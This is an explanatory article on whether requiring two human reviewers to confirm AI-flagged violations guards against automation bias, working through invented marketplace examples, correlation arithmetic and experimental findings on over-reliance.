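# Does requiring two reviewers before escalating an AI-flagged violation protect against automation bias?

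## What a two-reviewer rule is and what it is meant to prevent

A two-reviewer rule requires two people to confirm a suspicion before an organisation acts on it. Banks, online platforms and police forces apply such rules to software that searches large numbers of cases for fraud, forbidden content or a matching face. Each flag from the software marks a case as a suspected violation or match. If the reviewers confirm the flag, the organisation escalates by closing the account, stopping the payment, reporting the customer to an authority or making an arrest.

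The two-reviewer rule is older than AI flagging software. Financial firms call it the four-eyes principle, and Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* defines it as requiring a second person who is both independent and competent. When people review flags, the second reviewer is meant to stop a false flag (one on a case that is not a violation or match) that the first has let through. How often that happens depends a good deal on why the first reviewer made the mistake. One likely reason is that the flag itself swayed them, and the second reviewer usually sees the flag too.

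### One flag, from the software to the police

In an invented example, an online marketplace holds its sellers' earnings until they withdraw them, and its software gives every account a fraud score from 0 to 100. One seller's account is inactive for fourteen months. Then it makes eleven sales worth 9,400 euros in two days, and its bank details change. This pattern can appear after a thief takes over an account, and the software flags the account with a score of 93 and the reason "dormant account, sudden sales, new bank."

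The first reviewer reads the reason, sees the eleven sales and the new bank, and presses "confirm" after ninety seconds. The case moves to a second reviewer, whose screen shows the score, the reason and her colleague's confirmation. She confirms after forty seconds. The marketplace closes the account, freezes the money and reports the seller to the police.

The seller had inherited a camera collection and sold it, and he had changed banks the same week. The courier receipts for all eleven parcels were in the shipping system, and his message about the new bank was in the customer-service mailbox. Neither reviewer opened either system, though both had access.

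The flag was false, so each reviewer made a commission error by acting on a wrong machine output. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on experiments with simulated flight tasks and written scenarios, describes two ways of making this error. People may follow an automated directive without checking it against other information, or they may follow it although other information contradicts it. The marketplace reviewers did not check. They would have made the second kind of error if they had opened the courier receipts but dismissed them, reasoning that a clever thief would post real parcels. The difference matters for a two-reviewer rule because a second reviewer can make up for a colleague's failure to check by checking the evidence herself. It is less obvious what she adds if both reviewers have seen the evidence and give more weight to a score of 93.

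The usual explanation for such errors is automation bias, which means using a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. The EU's AI Act describes it as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output (European Commission, *Article 14*). Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call that wording legally convenient and scientifically simplified, and note that psychologists treat the bias mainly as a matter of where people direct their attention.

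A reviewer can make a commission error without automation bias, for example by weighing every record carefully and still confirming a false flag. The second reviewer at the marketplace may have relied on her colleague's confirmation and hardly noticed the score. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision rarely proves bias, and that establishing it usually takes a series of decisions.

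Commission errors can do great harm when an organisation repeats them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches. The system did not use AI. Its users accepted its errors despite substantial evidence to the contrary, preferring to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters had started stealing.

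Over-reliance is accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong, as both reviewers did here. Under-reliance is rejecting the advice when it is right. If a thief really had taken over the account and a reviewer who distrusted the software had released the account, the thief would have kept the 9,400 euros. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias can push people into under-reliance, which harms both the organisation and the people its decisions affect.

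### What the reviewers never see

Another kind of error, the omission error, is missing a problem because the machine did not report it. No reviewer in the case could have made or prevented one. For example, a thief might withdraw sums from a second stolen account that are small enough to keep the score below the marketplace's threshold. The software doesn't flag the account, the staff take that as a sign that all is well, and nobody checks the account.

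In one of Skitka's experiments, students monitored gauges and a map while an automated aid announced events and told them how to respond. They made an omission error when they failed to respond to an event the aid had not announced, and a commission error when they followed the aid's instruction although the gauges or the map contradicted it. They could make either error because they could see all the instruments the whole time, whereas reviewers of flags see only the cases the software has picked out.

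In a hypothetical marketplace with 10,000 accounts, thieves have taken over 100. The software flags 150 accounts, of which 80 are stolen and 70 belong to honest sellers. Even if two reviewers judged every flagged account correctly, the marketplace would still miss the other 20 stolen accounts, because they never reach a reviewer. Reviewers who made mistakes could miss more by releasing some of the 80. A rule that starts after the flag can therefore reduce only commission errors. To find the other 20, the marketplace would need a separate procedure for checking accounts the software did not flag.

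### How one rule differs from another

"Two people must confirm" leaves most of the procedure open. Six choices decide what the second person actually does.

| Choice | Options | The invented marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Order of review | Sequential (one after the other) or parallel (both at the same time) | Sequential |
| First reviewer's verdict | Hidden from the second reviewer or shown | Shown |
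| Machine's verdict | Hidden or shown, for each reviewer | Shown to both |
| Evidence | A summary, the full records, or different records for each person | Full records open to both, summary on the screen |
| Disagreement | Release, third reviewer, or discussion | Release |
| Tracing of errors | Errors recorded against each reviewer, or against the case only | Case only |

The standard example of the sequential form comes from banking. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024), an article for Citigroup's clients, describes a "maker", who creates a payment request, and a "checker", who approves it. This only loosely matches flag review, where the software is the maker, the first reviewer is already a checker, and the second reviewer checks the first reviewer's decision. A payment maker has done some work that the checker can inspect, but if the first reviewer leaves only a click, the second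 has only that click and the original flag to go on, unless she opens the records herself.

In a blind second review, the second reviewer does not know the first reviewer's verdict. Parallel reviews are usually blind, though two people working at one desk can see each other's reactions. Rules are often vague about whether the second review must be blind, as in the EU AI Act's requirement that two people "separately" verify certain biometric identifications.

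An organisation can hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second and still show both people the software's score of 93. Deleting the score from the screen would not fully hide the software's verdict, because a reviewer whose queue holds only flagged accounts knows that the software flagged each one. To conceal the verdict, the organisation would have to mix in accounts that the software had passed. Reviewing those accounts takes extra time, and probably few managers would choose to do it.

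*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes between whether a person can access the relevant cues and whether that person can detect them. At the marketplace, the reviewers could access the receipts, but these were two clicks away in another system, and the summary gave no hint that they existed. If the reviewers had lacked permission to open the shipping system, adding a third and a fourth person with the same permissions would not have helped. The seller is protected by an independent check, meaning that a reviewer examines the underlying evidence, and no number of people merely agreeing with an earlier verdict can replace it.

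A reviewer needs more than access to evidence. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses an account from earlier work, which holds that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In the marketplace, these are the authority to release an account, the means to understand the case, enough self-control to work attentively, and the will to do so. A second reviewer whose manager disapproves of every release has causal power formally but not in practice.

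The effect of a second review depends on how disagreements are resolved. If either reviewer can release the case by rejecting the flag, one attentive reviewer is enough to protect the seller. If a third reviewer decides, the attentive one may be outvoted two to one. If the reviewers discuss the case, she can explain what she found in the shipping system, but a senior colleague can also talk her out of it.

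The evidence is mixed on whether tracing errors to individual reviewers keeps both of them attentive. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but that comparison was made after the fact and may only show that careful people feel responsible. The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there, which is a good reason to log which records a reviewer opened and for how long, and to rely less on her own account of how she decided.

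### Three aims under one name

Organisations adopt two-person rules for at least three reasons: to catch honest mistakes, to stop one corrupt or malicious person from acting alone, and to spread responsibility for the decision. Official definitions often combine the first two. The glossary entry for *two-person control* from NIST, the US standards institute, calls for two people who can each detect "incorrect or unauthorized procedures", which covers both mistakes and misconduct. In advice on sanctions monitoring, Global Law Experts recommend that two people independently examine any decision to clear, block or escalate a match, and say this deters misconduct and reduces human error.

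Theft and liability seem to have shaped the practice more than honest error did. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017) traces it through nineteenth-century finance and transport. In 1855 a railway company sent gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks, and kept the keys apart so that nobody on the train could open them. A professional thief copied both keys with the help of insiders and stole the gold. Modern controls are still meant to guard against dishonest insiders. The security standard on G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* page presents dual authorization as a way to reduce insider threats, and suggests rotating the duty so that two people have less chance to collude.

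A two-reviewer rule's success against corrupt insiders is weak evidence that it protects against automation bias. Under the rule, a corrupt reviewer who wants to close a rival's account needs an accomplice, or at least a careless colleague, and most colleagues are honest. But when an AI flag is misleading, both reviewers see the same score and the same plausible reason, so two honest people can make the same mistake without talking to each other.

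A two-reviewer rule can also serve a separate purpose, which is to spread responsibility. Pedersen finds that a committee of American bankers reporting on safe-deposit boxes in 1904 was underlyingly concerned more with the companies' liability to their customers than with protection for its own sake. A second signature can help with liability even if the signer has read nothing, because the marketplace can tell a court that two trained people approved the closure. Sharing responsibility may even make the decision worse. Social loafing is the tendency to put in less effort when responsibility for a task is shared, and a reviewer who thinks of her colleague as the real safeguard has a reason to spend forty seconds on a case instead of four minutes.

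Whether a second reviewer protects against automation bias is a question only about honest error. A two-reviewer rule may be worth having for the other two reasons even if it does not protect against this bias.

### What would count as protection

Checking that two reviewers were present is easy but proves little about whether their oversight is effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a choice between simple checklists that may be ineffective and empirical tests that take a lot of resources. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

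A two-reviewer rule should escalate fewer false flags than a single reviewer would on the same cases, and it should be known how many true violations it releases and how much time it adds. The standard includes these losses because almost any second check lowers the number of escalations. In the earlier example of 150 flagged accounts, suppose that a single reviewer confirms all 80 thefts and 40 of the 70 false flags. If a second reviewer reads nothing and rejects one case in ten at random, the false flags escalated fall from 40 to 36 on average, but 8 stolen accounts also go back to the thieves. A second reviewer who opened the shipping records might release 20 of the 40 honest sellers and only 2 of the thefts. This is why Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, and other researchers treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, the branch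 of psychology that separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from their general readiness to say yes.

The second review also takes time. In this example it adds 120 reviews, and a thief may empty an account while a case waits in the queue. Under the standard on G5 Cybersecurity's page, organisations should weigh that risk when a situation calls for an immediate response. The fairest comparison would also include one reviewer who gets twice as long per case, since that would cost the same in wages.

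All of this assumes that somebody knows which flags were false. Experimenters can know because they plant the errors themselves, as Skitka did when she told her students that the gauges were always right and the aid was not always right. Organisations seldom know. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that for many decisions the unbiased true outcome is hard or impossible to establish. Among the sellers it flags, a marketplace hears only from those who appeal. The rate at which second reviewers overturn first ones doesn't show which flags were false either. A high rate may mean that second reviewers catch many false flags or that they release many thieves, and a low rate may mean that first reviewers are excellent or that second reviewers aren't checking.

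## How much two reviewers can help: the arithmetic

Compared with one reviewer, two may escalate half as many false flags, nearly as many, or more. The result depends on how often a reviewer confirms a false flag and on whether both reviewers tend to make that mistake on the same cases.

### The chance that both confirm a false flag

Let p be the chance that a reviewer confirms a false flag, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between two reviewers' verdicts on false flags. The verdicts are independent when ρ is 0 and always the same when ρ is 1.

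To find the chance that both confirm, score each verdict 1 for "confirm" and 0 for "release". The two scores multiply to 1 only when both reviewers confirm, so the chance of a double confirmation is the average of that product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two scores move together. Each score averages p, so the product of the averages is p². The covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, each of which is the square root of p(1 − p). Therefore:

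P(both confirm) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

p² is the chance that both reviewers would confirm a false flag if their verdicts were independent, and ρp(1 − p) is the extra chance from making mistakes on the same cases. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when reviewers confirm half of the false flags. It is zero when they confirm all or none of them, because then every verdict is the same.

In an invented example, the marketplace's software raises 1,000 flags in a month, of which 200 are false, and each reviewer has a chance p of 0.5 of confirming a false flag. One reviewer working alone escalates 100 of the false flags. If two reviewers must both confirm and they decide independently, the chance falls to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and they escalate 50. If the correlation ρ between their decisions on false flags is 0.6, the chance is 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.40, and they escalate 80.

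This assumes that people work as carefully in a pair as they do alone. If shared responsibility makes both reviewers less careful, so that p rises to 0.65 while ρ stays at 0.6, the chance that both confirm is 0.4225 + 0.1365 = 0.559. The pair then escalates about 112 false flags, 12 more than one reviewer working alone.

Correlation can't produce that result by itself. A pair never escalates more false flags than its first reviewer confirms, so it does worse than a lone reviewer only if the first reviewer is less careful than the lone reviewer would have been. A second reviewer who approves everything wastes her wages, but she adds no false escalations unless the first reviewer relaxes because she is there. The higher the correlation, the less carelessness it takes to make the pair worse than one person:

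| Correlation ρ | False flags escalated if p stays at 0.5 (one reviewer: 100) | The pair does worse than one reviewer if p rises above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 95 | 0.52 |

A negative correlation is also possible and would be better than independence. If one reviewer examines shipping records and the other examines customer messages, each may catch what the other misses. At ρ = −0.2, the pair would escalate only 40.

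### The price in missed violations

The same rule applies to the 800 true flags. If a reviewer has a 0.95 chance of confirming a true flag, one reviewer escalates 760 and releases 40. Two independent reviewers have a 0.95² = 0.9025 chance of both confirming it, so they escalate 722 and release 78. Requiring the second reviewer therefore prevents 50 false escalations but releases 38 more thieves.

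When both reviewers must confirm a flag, either can release the case alone. A second reviewer therefore gives every case another chance of release, which reduces both true and false escalations. Escalating when either reviewer confirms would instead raise true escalations to 798 and false ones to 150.

With independent reviewers, requiring two is worthwhile if a wrongful closure does more than 38/50, or about three-quarters, of the harm of a missed theft. The share of false flags that the second reviewer stops from being escalated is p minus the chance that both confirm, which simplifies to (1 − ρ)p(1 − p). The share of true flags lost has the same form. If ρ is 0.6 for true flags as well, requiring two reviewers prevents 20 false escalations and releases about 15 more thieves. Both numbers are lower than with independent reviewers, but their ratio is the same.

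The rate gets worse if the reviewers' verdicts correlate less on true flags than on false ones, which may well happen. Reviewers might release true violations through separate lapses of attention but confirm false flags because both believe the same misleading summary. With ρ at 0 for true flags and 0.6 for false ones, the marketplace would release 38 more thieves to prevent 20 false escalations.

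A manager could also cut false escalations by telling one reviewer to be stricter. The simplest signal detection model assumes that the strength of a reviewer's suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for true and false flags. In that model, a single reviewer strict enough to escalate only 50 false flags would escalate about 667 true ones. Two independent reviewers would escalate 722 for the same number of false ones, so they are clearly better at telling true flags from false. At 80 false escalations, the stricter single reviewer would escalate about 734 true flags, compared with 745 for a pair with ρ at 0.6. Most of that pair's effect comes from escalating less readily, which a single reviewer could also do.

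### One quantity to measure

The value of the second reviewer comes down to a single number, the chance that she confirms a false flag that the first reviewer has already confirmed. Dividing the chance that both confirm by p gives

P(second confirms, given that the first did) = p + ρ(1 − p)

In the example, the second reviewer confirms 50% of the false flags that reach her if the two reviewers are independent, and 80% if ρ is 0.6. If ρ is 0.6 and p is 0.65, she confirms 86%. An organisation that knew this percentage could judge the second review without separating p from ρ. At 80%, the second reviewer stops one in five of these false flags. The organisation would still need to check that the first reviewer confirms no more false flags than she would if she were the only reviewer.

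Nuclear engineers have used the same equation for decades to estimate how likely a second human error is after a first. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that the equations of a standard method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), all reduce to this form, with a "degree of dependence" in place of ρ. THERP sets it at 5% for low dependence, 14.3% for moderate and 50% for high. Analysts have applied these values unchanged for over forty years, although they never had a documented technical basis and the THERP handbook recommended revising them when data became available. People designing a review procedure therefore can't simply look up a value for ρ.

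ρ can be estimated from counts. In the example, the first reviewer confirms 100 false flags and both reviewers confirm 80. Independent reviewers would both have confirmed 50. The excess is 30 out of a possible 50, so ρ is 0.6. When Yang and Park applied this method to students operating a simulated nuclear plant, they got values from about 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each value comes from 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. They also had to take the error rate for unconnected actions, 0.001, from another method. One of the actions failed in a third of the trials, and using that rate instead would lower one of their estimates from 53% to about 30%. An estimate of ρ for reviewers would be just as unreliable without a good measurement of how often they confirm false flags when they work alone.

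The review logs don't show what share of false flags the second reviewer confirms. With ρ at 0.6 for both kinds of flag, the first reviewer confirms 860 cases and the second rejects about 35 of them (20 false flags and 15 thefts), so the log shows 96% agreement. Agreement would also be 96% if she had rejected 35 false flags and no thefts, confirming 65% of the false flags that reached her, or if she had rejected 35 thefts and confirmed every false flag. Even a perfect second reviewer would agree 88% of the time, because 760 of the 860 cases are real thefts.

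To tell these reviewers apart, the marketplace needs cases with known answers. It could plant some in the queue, or thoroughly investigate a random sample of the cases that first reviewers confirm. Engineers have the same problem with backup systems. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes one solution, which is to test two parts together as a single system and count how often both fail.

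### Why two people make the same mistake

Reviewers' verdicts can correlate even if the reviewers don't influence each other. Suppose that 100 of the 200 false flags look very much like theft, and each reviewer confirms each of these with probability 0.9. The other 100 are obvious mistakes, which each reviewer confirms with probability 0.1. The average p is still 0.5. Even if the reviewers never learn each other's verdicts, they will both confirm 81 of the persuasive false flags and one of the obvious ones, 82 in all instead of 50. The correlation is 0.64, and it arises entirely because some false flags are more persuasive than others.

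The flag itself can lead both reviewers to make the same mistake, because they see the same score and reason. A shared evidence screen can do the same, because a receipt missing from the summary is missing for both. Shared training adds to the problem if it has taught everyone that a dormant account with a new bank means theft.

A backup adds little when it works in the same way on the same input, as the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 showed in 1996. Downer recounts that the guidance computer produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. Control passed to an identical backup, which did the same milliseconds later, and the rocket broke apart. If two parts each fail once in 10,000 uses, multiplying those chances gives one joint failure in 100 million uses, but engineers who do this assume that the failures have no common cause. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four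 engines of a British Airways jet.

If the second reviewer can see the first verdict, one person's error can also influence the other. Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, a paper on checking in high-hazard industries, warn that information passed on before the second check can give the checker a false expectation and lead her to miss the error. At a UK nuclear company, they found that two-person checks had become superficial and routine. Some staff believed that someone else would spot any errors, and people checking a superior's work might not raise concerns. These observations don't include a measured rate of missed errors, but similar problems could arise when a second reviewer sees "confirmed" beside a senior colleague's name.

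Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second removes only the influence of one reviewer on the other. Even if the score were hidden too, both would still see the same incomplete summary. The screen itself may also matter. In a preliminary analysis, Yang and Park found that dependence between consecutive actions by the same student was about 26 percentage points lower when the actions took place in different areas of the display, but two reviewers may behave differently from one student.

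It is often hard to tell afterwards whether people made the same mistake or left the work to each other. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed after more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Switches had apparently been installed upside down. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers made each one less thorough, but they may equally have worked hard on documents that did not reveal the fault. In the formula, Norman's explanation is a rise in p and the alternative is a high ρ.

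### When adding people makes things worse

After the September 11 attacks, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons: an added component can cause a failure that disables all the others, people leave work to each other, and organisations take bigger risks when they feel protected.

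Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's example of a failure that disables everything, an aircraft engine. An extra engine may keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it may also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan says Boeing weighed these chances when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or more. An extra reviewer cannot cause a false escalation in this way, because she cannot escalate alone. But she can release a thief alone, so the engine argument applies to missed violations. Three independent reviewers would escalate only 686 of the 800 thefts.

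The risk-taking argument applies to managers more than to reviewers. Sagan thinks it explains the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers at the booster's manufacturer dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them that a second rubber seal backed up the first. The cold weakened both seals. Other accounts blame pressure to launch or NASA's rules for accepting risk, so the case is weak evidence for the argument. At the marketplace, a manager who trusts the second review might lower the score that triggers a flag. If that raises the number of false flags from 200 to 300 and reviewers are as careful as before, a pair with p at 0.5 and ρ at 0.6 escalates 120 of them, more than the 100 that one reviewer escalated before.

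Shirking is the argument that matters most for a two-reviewer rule, but Sagan's own figures favour adding a second person. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) sets out these figures, in which one guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, until it reaches zero with six guards. Two guards are each 60% effective. If they fail independently, both fail 16% of the time, compared with 25% for one guard. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, who measured shirking in the laboratory, also interpret these figures as a gain for crews of two or three.

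They add that people who know about each other are not independent, and correlation can reverse the result. If each of two guards has a 0.40 chance of failing, both fail with probability 0.16 + 0.24ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. That exceeds a single guard's 25% failure rate once ρ is above 0.375. Under a gentler assumption that Bunn finds more plausible, each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, and the pair fails less often than one guard until ρ passes about 0.51. With a multiplier of 0.95, that threshold rises to about 0.82.

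In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a security force under these hypotheses. Shirking alone made the force inefficient without making security worse, but it increased the damage when the simulation also allowed terrorists to infiltrate the guards. The first result depends partly on how much each guard's effectiveness is assumed to fall as the force grows. In an earlier version of the study, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that it fell to 55% when the force doubled in size, so the doubled force still had 10% more power. If effectiveness had fallen below 50%, doubling would have weakened the force.

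These models set the amount of shirking in advance, whereas Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives it from incentives. Each member of a team decides how much effort to spend looking independently for an error, and all suffer the same punishment if nobody finds it. Extra care by one member matters only when all the others miss the error. If each of two reviewers misses a false flag with probability p, the reward for taking a little more care is only p times what it would be for a reviewer working alone, so both take less care and p rises.

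Cheng finds that a larger team fails less often only if the elasticity of the marginal cost of monitoring is greater than 1. This means that when a reviewer lowers her chance of a miss by 1%, the cost of the next small improvement goes up by more than 1%. If the cost climbs that steeply, a weaker incentive makes her give up only a little care. Suppose that the elasticity is constant over the relevant range and that p is 0.5 for a reviewer working alone. The model then gives these results for the 200 false flags:

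| Elasticity | p for each member of a pair | False flags the pair escalates (one reviewer: 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 79 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 126 |

The middle row applies if every minute spent on a case cuts the remaining chance of a miss by the same proportion, which makes the elasticity exactly 1. Each reviewer in a pair then spends half as long as a lone reviewer would, and together they catch exactly as much as she does. The pair does better than a lone reviewer if the first minutes are the most productive, and worse if reviewers spend those minutes rereading the summary and only reach the decisive record later. The second case may describe the marketplace, where reviewers had to open another system to find the courier receipts.

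In Cheng's model, reviewers face a penalty only for missing errors. But a reviewer of flags may get into more trouble for clearing a thief than for closing an honest seller's account, which gives her a reason to confirm flags whether or not she has a colleague. The model also assumes that reviewers' misses are independent. If p rises to 0.63, as in the first row, and ρ is 0.6, the pair escalates about 107 false flags instead of the 79 expected with independent misses, and the benefit disappears.

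None of these models measures how much less careful people actually become. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed how strong these effects were among guards, and proposed measuring them in mock attacks. He wanted outside teams to design the exercises, because he doubted that guard forces would seriously consider that their own members might be shirking.

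## Does one reviewer check the flag? Experiments with single reviewers

The calculation for paired review starts with p, the chance that one reviewer confirms a false flag. In experiments where people worked alone with a machine, the equivalent figure ranged from about one in eight to two in three. Some of those who went along with the machine never looked at the other evidence, while others looked but didn't take it in, which a second reviewer may also do.

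### Wrong instructions and accurate gauges

The highest figure comes from Skitka's first flight-task study. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and the buttons to press. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. The students had been told to trust the gauges and map if the aid contradicted them.

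On average, the students followed 3.92 of the 6 wrong directives, or 65%. Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six. They guessed that the aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they weren't following it out of a belief that it was infallible. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to follow more of the wrong directives.

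The study has no baseline for this kind of error, because the students without an aid had no directives to follow. Some of the wrong presses may have been slips by students busy with a joystick. Students with the aid also responded correctly to more of the 100 events, about 89 compared with 84 for those without it.

If every student had been 65% likely to follow each wrong directive, only about 8% would have followed all six. In fact 23% did, so some students habitually followed directives and others were more inclined to check. This mildly favors a two-reviewer rule, because random pairing will often put a follower with a checker, so differences between people don't make two reviewers fail together the way persuasive cases do. Two independent students would both have followed about 43% of the wrong directives. Skitka later tested real pairs.

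### Did they look at the gauges?

Skitka's software recorded button presses but not eye movements, so it couldn't show whether a student who obeyed the aid against the gauges had never looked at them or had looked and believed the aid anyway. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 200 other students written scenarios that supplied the evidence. In one, a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down repeatedly, as the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges changed.

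Skitka scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01 in the cockpit scenario and just as close to zero in scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor. In the cockpit, most students followed whichever source was more reliable. People who had both readings in front of them showed no general preference for the computer, so Skitka concluded that the students in the flight task had probably failed to look at the gauges.

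The argument is indirect because it compares a busy person at a simulator with an unhurried one who sees both readings on a page, along with how far to trust each. The average of zero also hides a split in the cockpit scenario, where one cluster of students leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges.

Students also preferred acting to doing nothing. In the reactor scenario, one source indicated a need for an emergency shutdown and the other indicated no problem. Students chose to shut down in about 68% of cases when the computer indicated the need and in about 69% when the gauges did. They were more inclined to shut down when failing to act might release radioactivity. In the car scenario, they were inclined to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood but not in a dangerous one, where stopping was also risky.

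This may explain part of the 65% in the flight task, where the aid always prompted students to act and the gauges mostly indicated that no action was needed. Flag review is lopsided in the same way, because a flag calls for action and the evidence against it usually just indicates that nothing is wrong. A reviewer who dreads releasing a thief is in much the same position as the reactor supervisor. If she confirms flags out of that fear, she would do the same with a warning from a customer, and hiding the software's score from her would not help. A second reviewer with the same fear would also lean toward confirming the flag.

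### People who looked and still missed it

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people checked. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm came on and an automated aid named the fault. To verify the diagnosis, students had to click on hidden readings, which then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer logged every check. The students had trained on the system for 4.5 hours and passed a test on it. The experimenters also explicitly warned them to verify each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

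The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. On that fault, 18 of the 42 students with an aid ordered the wrong repair, while 13 of the 14 without one got it right. So the fault was not especially hard, and most of the errors came from having the aid.

Skitka's account implies that the 18 would have skipped the check, but only seven skipped any of it. The other 11 opened every reading they needed, and those readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it went through the contradictory readings at their usual pace.

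Manzey and colleagues suspected that some students had looked at the readings without taking them in, and ran a second experiment with 88 students to test this. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it, and six of them had not opened everything they needed to check it. Of the other five, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the real flow was much lower. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he couldn't clearly say why he had followed it anyway. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had comparable gaps in what they remembered.

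These are very small numbers, and a memory test can't establish what a person saw. The three students may have read the flow correctly, chosen the aid's answer, and then remembered a flow that fitted it. Either way, they opened the decisive evidence and it didn't change their decision.

A reviewer can therefore open a record without checking it independently. If the first reviewer at the invented marketplace never opened the courier receipts, a manager can order the second reviewer to open them. But a reviewer who opens them because she has to may learn as little as these students did, and the access log would still show a complete check. The time spent on each record is more informative but still hard to use, because on the faults that the aid diagnosed correctly, the students who later made the error spent as long on each reading as everyone else.

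### Inspecting after a robot

A Berlin experiment also found that people can search an image and still miss what is there. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Each image was blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the experimenters could record where people searched and for how long. One group worked alone, while the other received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with the defects it had found marked in red.

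The robot marked every defect on the first 240 boards but missed five on the last 80. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of these on average, and students working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered around 90% of each image, took about the same time and reported putting in a lot of effort, so a supervisor watching them would have had no reason to think either group less diligent.

The statistical evidence is weak. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same statistic gives about 0.07. The experiment was designed to test for social loafing, but the students also had good reason to relax after many boards in a row on which the robot had missed nothing. Missing the five defects was an omission error, because the robot had failed to mark them. The results therefore don't show whether people would have removed a false mark,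 which is what a reviewer of flags has to do.

### Faces with a verdict attached

Face matching comes closer to flag review, because people judge one case at a time with a verdict already in front of them. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, analysed answers from 343 volunteers who judged whether each of 12 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some volunteers saw only the photographs. The others also saw a label on every pair, either "same person" or "different people", and were told either that a computer had produced the labels or that a human had. About half of the volunteers who saw labels saw a given pair labelled "same person", and the rest saw it labelled "different people", regardless of the correct answer.

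| Label on the pair | Volunteers answered "same" when the people were different | Volunteers answered "same" when it was one person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

A "same person" label on photographs of two different people is a false flag. Volunteers confirmed 25% of these flags, so p in this experiment was 0.25. Volunteers who saw no label made the same mistake 19% of the time, so the label accounts for only about a quarter of the wrong confirmations (6 in every 25). The rest came from the difficulty of the task, because the experimenters had chosen pairs that commercial software rated as very similar. Removing automation bias completely would have left most of these errors in place.

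The labels made no clear difference to how well volunteers could tell matching from non-matching faces, but they changed how much resemblance volunteers needed to see before answering "same". This differs from the inattention that Manzey and colleagues describe, and it isn't always unreasonable. Someone who knows that the software is usually right should accept somewhat weaker evidence when it reports a match. But her answer then partly reflects the software's verdict, so an organisation that treats it as separate confirmation counts that verdict twice. If a second reviewer adjusts in the same way, the organisation counts it a third time.

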